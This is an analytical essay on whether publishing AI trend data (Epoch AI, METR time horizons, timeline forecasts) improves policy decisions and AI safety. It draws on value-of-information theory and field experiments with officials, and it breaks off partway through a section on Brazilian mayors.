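# Does informing policymakers and businesses about AI trends make AI safer?

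## What is the claim, and who acts on it?

Most of the people whose choices shape artificial intelligence do not build it. Legislators write rules for AI models they cannot test, and investors commit money to data centres years before anyone knows what the AI systems running there will be able to do. Several organisations try to help by measuring AI progress and publishing the results. Some of the people who do or fund this work hope it will also make AI safer, meaning that it will lower the chance of serious harm from accidents, misuse or systems that escape human control.

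One of these organisations is the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that if we all know more about AI, "we will make better decisions on average". The reasoning is that public data narrows a gap in knowledge. By default, a few people who work closely on the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get only a limited and delayed view.

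Sevilla's claim is that decisions will be better "on average," so particular decisions may still turn out worse. Sevilla also expects to disagree with some of the decisions that Epoch's work informs. The claim does not mention safety, so it would take a separate argument to show that better decisions make AI safer. Epoch takes no side on whether faster AI progress would benefit society, and it makes no official policy recommendations.

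Funders and charities call this sort of reasoning a theory of impact, which is the chain of steps by which they expect an activity to produce its intended benefit. It is closely related to a "theory of change", which *Pathways for Change* (2024), a guide for policy campaigners, defines as a conceptual model for achieving a collective vision. The decision-makers here are the people and bodies whose choices shape how AI is built, used or regulated, such as ministers, legislators, officials, executives and investors. They receive AI trend information, meaning data, measurements and forecasts about changes in AI's inputs, abilities, costs, use and effects.

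Compute, the arithmetic that chips carry out to train and run AI models, is the input that gets the most attention. In a November 2026 analysis in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, Josh You estimated that spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

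Costs, by contrast, are falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

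Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale to track AI abilities over time. A high score on the index does not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

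METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

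METR's original chart showed the length of tasks AI models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the latest update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but lagged on tasks that called for judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

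Trend information includes much more than these measures. The October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), covered the number of AI agents that could soon exist, a more than twofold rise in near-daily AI use, and trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia.

### The steps in between

For any of this to make AI safer, six things have to hold:

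1. The information is accurate.
2. It reaches someone with the power to act on it.
3. That person believes it.
4. The person decides differently because of it.
5. The new decision lowers the risk from AI.
6. None of this would have happened anyway, or at least not as soon.

One of Sevilla's examples shows how easily the chain from informing policymakers to making AI safer can break in the middle. Some laws place duties only on models above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Sevilla writes that Epoch might estimate how many developers such a rule would affect, and point out that a government that wants to keep the number small will have to raise the threshold.

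Suppose the estimate is right, and the official drafting the law trusts it and raises the threshold. This is a better decision in that the rule now fits the government's aims more closely. Whether AI is safer depends on whether the developers the law no longer covers were dangerous, which can't be determined from a count of developers. If they were, accurate information has increased the risk. And if the ministry's own analysts were about to produce the same count, Epoch's estimate made no difference.

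If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The 80% is an invented figure, and a one-in-four chance of improving a very large decision may be well worth funding. Still, one strong step isn't enough, because even excellent data does nothing for safety if no minister reads it. The later sections test the steps against field experiments, the policy record and formal models.

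### How officials use research

The chain describes evidence that settles a particular decision. Scholars call this instrumental use, and the sociologist Carol Weiss, who spent years working with the US government, thought it uncommon. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions she thought necessary for a study to decide anything. Someone with authority must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must fit the terms of the choice, and its findings must be clear and well supported. They must also reach the decision-makers while they are still considering the issue, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". When single studies did have a direct effect, it was usually on low-level, narrow decisions.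 Whether to regulate AI at all is surely not a decision of that kind, though where to set a compute threshold may be.

Weiss believed that research mostly works through conceptual use, gradually changing how people think without any one finding deciding a policy. Carrie Conaway quotes an earlier article in which Weiss observed that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". METR's chart plausibly has this kind of influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

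Weiss acknowledged that conceptual use has weaknesses. Wrong generalisations spread along with right ones, sensational findings crowd out important ones, and advocates of almost any policy can find some research to support it. The METR chart is an example of the first problem, since MIT Technology Review reports that people often misread it. Conceptual use is also slow. Weiss later guessed that decision-makers might take five or ten years, or more, to respond to accumulated, consistent evidence. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double fifteen times in five years.

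Evidence also has a symbolic use, when people cite it to justify a choice they have already made. Weiss described agencies that used research to deflect criticism, or that allied themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. A minister who has decided to subsidise data centres can quote the growth of compute spending, and so can a minister who has decided to restrict them. Influence is therefore hard to prove, because a citation in a law or a speech looks the same whether the evidence changed the decision or only justified it afterwards. Weiss still thought research could sometimes overcome political resistance, and wrote that findings stand a better chance when they meet "ready-made partisans who will fight" for them.

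### Who does the measuring, and for whom

Jess Whittlestone, then at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, made an early proposal for governments to track AI themselves in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no systematic measures of AI and relied on convening experts, which was slow. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect changes. A government that monitored AI might notice, for instance, that tools for attacking computer systems were developing faster than tools for defending them, and fund defence.

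Their best evidence that measurement can change behaviour came from facial analysis. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its systems. The next year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. IBM's response is instrumental use in Weiss's sense, and it fits her conditions well because the fault was specific, IBM could fix it, and publicity gave it a reason to. Few questions about the general direction of AI fit those conditions as well.

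Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to keep the core of this work in-house, though they could contract out parts of it. Government teams would measure what policymakers needed to know, and the state would build technical skill and depend less on others. They predicted that otherwise surprises from industry would lead to hurried and badly informed laws, and the private sector would pay for measurement that served narrow commercial interests.

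Others did step in, although most of the best-known are nonprofits. Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, and became an organisation in April 2022. It first aimed to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, and it worked closely with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* described the organisation's purpose as "better governance" of the economic transition that advanced AI might bring, by providing information about when new developments might happen and what could influence them.

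By 2025 the audience was much wider. Sevilla named journalists and AI developers among the readers, and the paying clients included Google, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an electric power research institute, and hardware, energy and investment firms. Epoch says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government. It now describes its audience even more broadly. In *Making sense of AI*, it says it wants to be useful to anyone working towards good outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs".

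A wider audience gives the information more chances to reach someone with power, but the people who receive it want different things. For example, Epoch staff who knew the trends unusually well drew very different conclusions about what to do. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that creates data to help AI automate work.

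METR, whose work is closer to safety, describes its task as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) names two uses for its research, risk management inside companies and risk tracking by governments.

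The Forecasting Research Institute, also a nonprofit, asks subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, to estimate the probability and timing of developments in AI. Stanford University's AI Index publishes a yearly report of data on the field for general readers, and Epoch has been one of its partners.

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. It is part of the British government, was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and tests advanced models with its own technical staff. Ministers therefore have evidence that does not depend on a nonprofit's funding or priorities.

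The International AI Safety Report compiles existing research for governments, which asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England. It makes no measurements of its own. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative. Like Epoch, the report does not recommend specific policies, as the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026* notes. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report, so a nonprofit's measurement can reach ministers who don't follow its work directly.

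### A modest claim and a strong one

Sevilla's claim is modest. It would be true if better information improved decisions by a small amount on average, even if many decisions did not change and a few got worse. People who give money or a career to this work usually need something stronger, namely that informing decision-makers is among the best ways to make AI safer. That is a ranking. It depends on how large the improvement is, what it costs, and what the same people and money could have done elsewhere, for example in technical safety research or in campaigning for a particular law. Sevilla does not make this stronger claim in *What is Epoch?*

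*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, comes closer to the claim. It argues that governments must act before anyone builds catastrophically dangerous systems, or systems that can automate AI research, and that they can't know when to act without tracking what AI can do. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a model without officials knowing it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. This goes much further than Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to test commercially available systems and ruled out privileged access to company secrets.

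If the argument is right, restraint requires information, but that doesn't establish the strong claim. A government may already have enough good information, in which case one more chart adds little. It may also lack the will or the legal power to use what it has. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so current methods can do only part of the tracking it calls for. A few clearly improved decisions, with no comparable harm elsewhere, would be substantial evidence for the modest claim. Supporting the strong claim would require estimating how much risk those decisions removed and comparing that with what the same effort would have achieved in other work.

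## When does better information make a decision better?

Economists and statisticians put a number on a better decision by comparing two versions of the same choice. In one, the decision-maker acts on prior belief, meaning whatever they believe already. In the other, they wait for a signal, such as a warning or a reassurance, and then act. The value of information is the expected result of the second minus the expected result of the first:

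value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here a is an action the decision-maker can take, s is a signal they might receive, and P(s) is its probability. U(a) is how good the action's result is by the decision-maker's own standards. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The first term is the expected value of choosing the best action after each possible signal, averaged over the signals. The second is the expected value of the best action without a signal.

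For a single rational agent, free information never has a negative expected value. The mathematician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the jockey. Good answered that the fuller probability leads to better bets on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds a forerunner of it in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had an earlier version in a note from the 1920s, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

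The idea behind the proof is that someone who receives a signal can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so the first term can't fall below the second. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing an action for each signal to choosing a tax regime for each US state. A government that can choose state by state will do at least as well as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country, because it could still pick the same regime everywhere.

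Information adds no expected value to a decision when the same action is best after every possible signal. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is positive only if there is some chance that the information will affect the decision. A true, surprising and important finding about AI can therefore be worth nothing to a particular minister.

### A worked example

Suppose a government office must decide whether to prepare for a dangerous AI capability, such as breaking into the software that runs a power grid. The office loses 2, in any unit, by preparing. If the capability arrives, an unprepared office loses 10 and a prepared one loses 4. These figures are invented.

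If the capability arrives with probability p, the average loss is 10p from doing nothing and 2 + 4p from preparing. Preparing has the lower average loss when p is greater than 1/3.

An office that puts the probability at 0.25 will do nothing, because it expects to lose 2.5 that way and 3 if it prepares. With perfect information, it would prepare only when the capability was coming. It would lose 6 in that quarter of cases and nothing in the others, for an average of 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.0.

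Real trend reports are sometimes wrong. Suppose one warns in 80% of the cases where the capability is coming and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, the office's probability that the capability is coming rises from 0.25 to 0.57 after a warning and falls to 0.08 without one. The office prepares when the report warns and does nothing otherwise, which reduces its expected loss to 2.0. The report is therefore worth 0.5, half as much as perfect information. Good's result is about averages, so the report can still mislead in a particular case. In 15% of cases, the office loses 2 by preparing for a capability that never comes.

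The same report is worth nothing to an office that starts out more relaxed or more worried.

| Prior probability | After a warning | After a reassurance | Value of the report | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.6 |

At a prior of 0.1, a warning triples the office's estimate but leaves it just short of 1/3, so the office still does nothing. At a prior of 0.7, the estimate stays above 1/3 even after a reassurance, so the office still prepares. The report has value only for priors between 1/9 and 2/3. Its value is highest, at 0.8, when the prior is exactly 1/3 and the office is indifferent between preparing and doing nothing.

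Doctors face the same problem when they order tests. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only if the probability is between the two.

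So far the office has read every report and been free to act on it. Suppose it can do both only one time in five, because the report comes out after the budget closes or a minister has already promised something else. The report's value drops from 0.5 to 0.1. A perfect report would be worth 0.2, and the flawed one would be worth the same if the office could read and act on it two times in five. In this example, doubling the chance that the office can use the report adds as much value as removing all of its errors.

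### What the proof takes for granted

Information is rarely free. Ahmed and Salow point out that information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. An official who reads every new chart spends at least time. If a report is worth 0.1 to the office and the staff time needed to read it is worth 0.2, the office should leave it unread.

Skyrms notes that Good's agent is also certain to revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. An office that trusts the report too much fails the first condition. If its prior is 0.1 but it prepares whenever the report contains a warning, its expected loss is 1.04, compared with 1.00 without the report. At a prior of 0.01, the same credulity raises its expected loss by 0.36, nearly all of it from false alarms. The information is the same in each case, so the harm comes from how the office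 uses it.

The observation must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. A public forecast can also change what it predicts, if it attracts investors to AI and so brings forward the predicted date. Unlike Good's lone agent, rivals who respond to the same information can be harmed by it even if each reasons perfectly.

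Philosophers have found stranger exceptions. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. They may then bet 60 cents, to win a dollar, on whether the position's number is odd or even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The person loses in the same way at every position, and so would do better not to look. Few policy questions have answers that alternate like this, and some philosophers reject this description of the case.

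A more practical worry is that many officials couldn't give a single probability for a dangerous capability, only a range such as 10% to 50%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. Most honest beliefs about the future of AI are probably imprecise, so the theorem provides a weaker guarantee for decisions about AI than for bets on horse races.

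Even where the theorem holds, an investor who learns that AI is improving faster than expected may make a much better investment while increasing the risk for everyone else.

### Comparing two reports

The statistician David Blackwell's work shows when one measure of AI progress can be called the most informative. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition in which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every possible decision. An equivalent test, explained in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, is whether someone who had only the better signal could produce the worse one by adding random noise. Blackwell proved in 1951 that the two tests agree when the world has two possible states, and later work extended the proof.

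This standard is demanding, and in many pairs of reports neither one meets it against the other. The report from the worked example catches 80% of true cases and raises false alarms in 20% of the others. A more cautious report might catch 50% of true cases and raise false alarms in 5% of the others. For an office with a prior of 0.1, the first report is worth nothing and the cautious one is worth 0.11, because its rare warnings are strong enough to justify preparing. For an office with a prior of 0.5, the first report is worth 0.4 and the cautious one is worth nothing, because the absence of a warning is too weak a reason not to prepare.

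An organisation that measures AI can't choose the best report without knowing who will read it and what they already believe. A sceptical finance ministry needs evidence that rarely raises a false alarm, while an office that is already preparing and wonders whether it can safely stop needs evidence that rarely misses a real danger.

### Do AI timelines change anyone's plans?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, often matching human experts at nearly all mental work or transforming the world in some other way. They are among the most discussed kinds of AI trend information, but some people who worry about AI think discussing them is a waste of effort.

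In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that we had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. Elmore wrote this as the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. Elmore concluded that most new forecasts don't bear on any good plan, and that a plan that every small update can upset is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". Elmore recommended choosing interventions that work on any timeline, but accepted that a careful estimate can inform someone's own work, and that planning a career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

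Elmore had also seen forecasts make decisions worse. Some people gave up projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for quicker ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median of a forecast, the date with half the probability on either side, as a deadline after which nothing would count.

In terms of the formula, Elmore recommends a plan that is best at every probability. Forecasts would be worth nothing to someone who had such a plan, because no forecast could change their choice. Michael Dickens replied in support, adding that no amount of forecasting will ever give much confidence about how AI will go. He thought slowing AI down was the plan that worked in the most scenarios.

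But a plan that works in every scenario may not be the best one in each. The office in the worked example could always prepare. It would then never lose more than 6, and its regret would be at most 2, the amount wasted by preparing unnecessarily. At a prior of 0.25, though, it would lose 3 on average, compared with 2 if it followed the report. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, the philosopher Toby Ord says one common mistake about timelines is choosing the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact.

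The case for a pause campaign may also depend on timing. Another participant in the exchange with Elmore, calebp, asked how soon serious incidents would come and how quickly a campaign should spend its money and people. David Kristoffersson relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replied that political capital grows with use, and that people will only see a pause as the answer to an incident if they already know the idea. If Elmore is right about political capital, the campaign should start now on any timeline, whereas timing is crucial if Shulman is right. Their disagreement is about how politics works, so a better forecast of AI progress can't settle it.

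Forecasts can be valuable even if they rarely change plans, because the value of information depends on what someone might do in response, judged before they know what they will learn. The office with a prior of 0.25 receives a reassurance 65% of the time, and each time it continues to do nothing. After several quiet years, someone might conclude that the reports were useless, although each was worth 0.5 before the office read it. Elmore may be right that most updates change no good plan, but they would be worthless only if none of them could have changed one.

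### Which updates matter, and for whom

The commenter tlevin listed questions whose answers depend on timing: which US administration will make the most important decisions, when philanthropists should spend their money, whether to go to graduate school, and whether the most transformative AI will resemble today's systems closely enough for today's safety research to apply.

Another commenter, OscarD, illustrated the first of these with people deciding which US political party to specialise in influencing. If the key decisions come before January 2029, the current Republican administration will make them. After that, OscarD put the Democrats' chance of holding the presidency at about 50%. Let q be the probability that the decisions come before January 2029. A Republican specialist then has the right contacts with probability q + (1 − q)/2, and a Democratic specialist with probability (1 −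 q)/2. Someone who would be equally good at either job should choose the Republicans whatever q is, so timelines don't affect their choice. But someone who would be three times as effective with Democrats should choose the Democrats if q is below one half, and the Republicans if it is above.

Forecasts do sometimes cross such a line. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028, which means he now thought it more likely than not to happen before January 2029. If the key political decisions come at about the same time, which is a large assumption, the specialist who is three times as effective with Democrats should have switched parties. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved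 his median by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid 2030, but both dates fall after January 2029, so anyone who relied on Lifland's forecast would have had no reason to switch.

The group's next report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported only slightly shorter timelines, so it probably changed few plans. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such forecasts suit a government that wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, but the party specialist needs one that includes the chance of governments slowing AI down.

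Tristan Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022) models a funder who is unsure whether advanced AI will come soon (median 2027) or later (median 2039). A funder who went from being nearly certain of the later date to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed their spending to match, would raise their chance of success by about 20%. The opposite change would raise it by 35%, because a funder who wrongly expects AI soon spends money that would have grown. When the funder's confidence in one of the forecasts shifted by less than 10 percentage points, there was little or no gain. The figures depend on Cook's own guesses about matters such as how quickly extra spending stops helping, but they fit the worked example, in which most of the value comes from large changes of mind.

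Cook's work also supports Elmore on one point. In an earlier paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and sometimes up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3%. Cook thought even the later forecast justified spending faster, so on that view a funder in 2022 didn't need a better forecast to know it should speed up. Under a different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeded 5% a year, even if AI was coming soon. A funder might have learned more from finding out which model was right than from another forecast.

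A forecast of when AI will automate AI research could determine a foundation's plans but be irrelevant to a researcher it funds. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note that its authors call rough, compares worlds in which AI automates all AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two dates are equally likely, planning for 2027 therefore makes sense only for people who can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30% to 50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. The authors think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. They doubt that funders do, because large sums take time to spend well, and suggest that funders plan for something closer to 2035.

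All of these plans should use the whole range of a forecast, not only its middle. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord notes that Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI soon, gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Ord told Wiblin, the interviewer, that his own median was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out the next nine months. A long project can still make sense. A book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter keeps four-fifths of its expected value. Elmore and Ord agree on this much, and following it would have stopped some of the people Elmore met from abandoning good projects.

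For policymakers, the size of the change in a forecast matters most. David Manheim, replying to Elmore, thought it was immaterial whether a country faced 90% unemployment or a threat to human existence in five years or seven, because it would need the same policies either way. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought the difference between two, five and 20 years did matter to decisions, but finer distinctions often didn't. This seems about right for legislation. If a law takes three years to pass and enforce, a government that expects a dangerous capability in two years needs emergency measures, while one that expects it in five or seven can legislate normally. Ord recounts that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period, which is easily enough to change what a government should do.

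The remaining disagreement is about who still needs to learn this. Tlevin argued that most of the people whose actions might matter most, including those in governments, had not grasped how soon powerful AI might arrive, and that well-grounded forecasts had already drawn their attention to it. Elmore accepted that some people still lacked information they needed, but thought that forecasts create panic and invite quibbling over dates, and that officials would listen more once the public was worried.

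In the worked example, tlevin's unconvinced official is the one with a prior of 0.1, for whom a single report is worthless. But if two reports both warn and their errors are independent, the official's estimate rises to 0.64, well past the threshold, and the pair is worth 0.18. Independent errors are hard to get. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on METR's time horizons, so an official who saw METR's chart and then that forecast received something closer to one warning than two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, although the inputs to each were partly his own guesses.

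## Do officials change course when they are shown evidence?

The government office in the worked example believed each report as much as it deserved and then chose the best action. Real officials may never open the report, may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing. Economists and political scientists have run experiments on all three possibilities by informing randomly chosen officials and comparing them with the others. Officials who look for evidence probably differ from those who don't, so without random selection, their curiosity or larger staff might explain why they adopted better policies.

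Few of these experiments concern AI. Most deal with subjects such as tax letters, preschools and bills about children, so applying their findings to AI requires further argument.

### Getting officials to look

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to use an online dashboard that showed what their own constituents thought about policy. Earlier surveys had found that legislators often misjudge those opinions, so many of them had something to learn about people whose votes they needed. Despite extensive outreach, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

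Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. A milder explanation for the low uptake is that legislators who feel sure they know their voters don't expect to learn anything from a dashboard. But that doesn't explain why the legislators who did look at it became no more accurate. Still, the dashboard covered voters' opinions, a subject on which most politicians consider themselves experts. Probably far fewer consider themselves experts on AI.

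Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested outreach on AI itself. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly varied the rest of the email. Some offices received expert information with links to fact sheets. Others received a story, such as one about competition between the US and China, or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

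The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information and 34% higher among those that received a story. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well.

These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. With invented baselines, a 28% increase would raise engagement from 5% to 6.4%, or from 20% to about 26%. Clicking on a fact sheet also doesn't mean that someone read it, and the experiment did not track what legislators later did about AI.

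The results on stories are awkward for organisations that publish measurements, because careful information attracted no more attention than an anecdote. The wrongful arrest of one man may be a good reason to regulate facial recognition, but a legislator can't tell from it how often such arrests happen or whether they are becoming more common.

A later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), reported that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more. Some US state legislatures meet for only a month a year, and these arguably need outside help the most. More encouragingly, offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. The emails were sent a year before the release of ChatGPT, so a similar email would reach a very different audience today.

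Many officials also have no use for information about AI trends, however well it is presented, because they don't expect to make decisions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that 57% of local policymakers thought they were unlikely to make any AI-related decisions in the next few years, while 30% thought it likely. Officials in the first group are probably right to ignore emails about AI trends, so an organisation with a small staff would do better to find the 30% than to write to everyone.

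### Do they believe it?

Officials tend to change their minds when they are shown evidence. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the US and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Lee chose the debates so that some findings would be more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Officials moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party, both in their beliefs about the facts and in the policies they preferred. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues checked the study in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and found it "nearly perfectly replicable". Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment with local officials across the US, in which strong evidence also shifted attitudes.

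*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared how government officials and the public answered the same factual questions. The officials knew more, but Republican and Democratic officials were just as far apart on the facts as ordinary voters were. This can be true even if officials learn from evidence. Suppose one official thinks a policy has a 20% chance of working and another thinks 60%, and a new study raises each estimate by 10 points. Both have learned something, but they still disagree by 40 points. Shared evidence about AI could therefore improve everyone's beliefs without bringing the parties closer to a common policy.

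A survey also shows officials the evidence directly, so it doesn't test whether the evidence would otherwise reach them, and they can say they now prefer another policy without having to act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) does more to address both limitations, through two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains mayors and represents their interests.

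In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study of such a programme with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets that the researchers estimated were worth about $36. Some officials received the result for free, so that the experiment would also measure the reactions of people who would not have paid for it.

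On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their original estimate to the study's result, though about a quarter of them did not change their estimates at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently less than statistical theory would recommend. They gave studies from Colombia or Jamaica no more weight than studies from the US, although Colombia and Jamaica are closer to Brazil in income. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news or results that confirmed what they already thought.

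The researchers measured these changes within minutes, so they don't know whether the changes lasted, and some officials may have wanted to please them. Few people tie their political identity to the question they were asked about, either. Even so, most of the mayors paid for the evidence and used it, which makes it hard to maintain that politicians simply ignore evidence.

Training can also change which kinds of evidence officials want. In *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, researchers randomly assigned deputy ministers in Pakistan to a course on telling cause from correlation, and tested how it affected a decision about deworming programmes. According to a World Bank blog post, those who took the course were willing to pay around $5,000 of public money for causal evidence, and became less willing to spend it on data that showed only correlations. The amount they would pay for a senior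 bureaucrat's advice did not change. Such a course could make officials better at reading AI research but also more sceptical of it, because a chart of rising AI abilities extends a line through past data and usually can't show what would happen under a different policy.

### From belief to action

The second experiment by Hjort and colleagues is the best evidence that informing politicians can change what governments do. It took place in late 2016 at a convention for mayors who were about to begin a four-year term. The sample was 1,818 municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on how to raise local tax revenue.

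The session covered reminder letters to taxpayers. An experienced local instructor showed an example letter and explained that such letters work because they state the deadline, mention possible fines or audits, and point out that most people pay on time. The instructor then presented the results of several randomised trials, including one in Peru in which simple reminders had raised compliance by 10%. The mayors could ask questions, and they took home a short printed summary.

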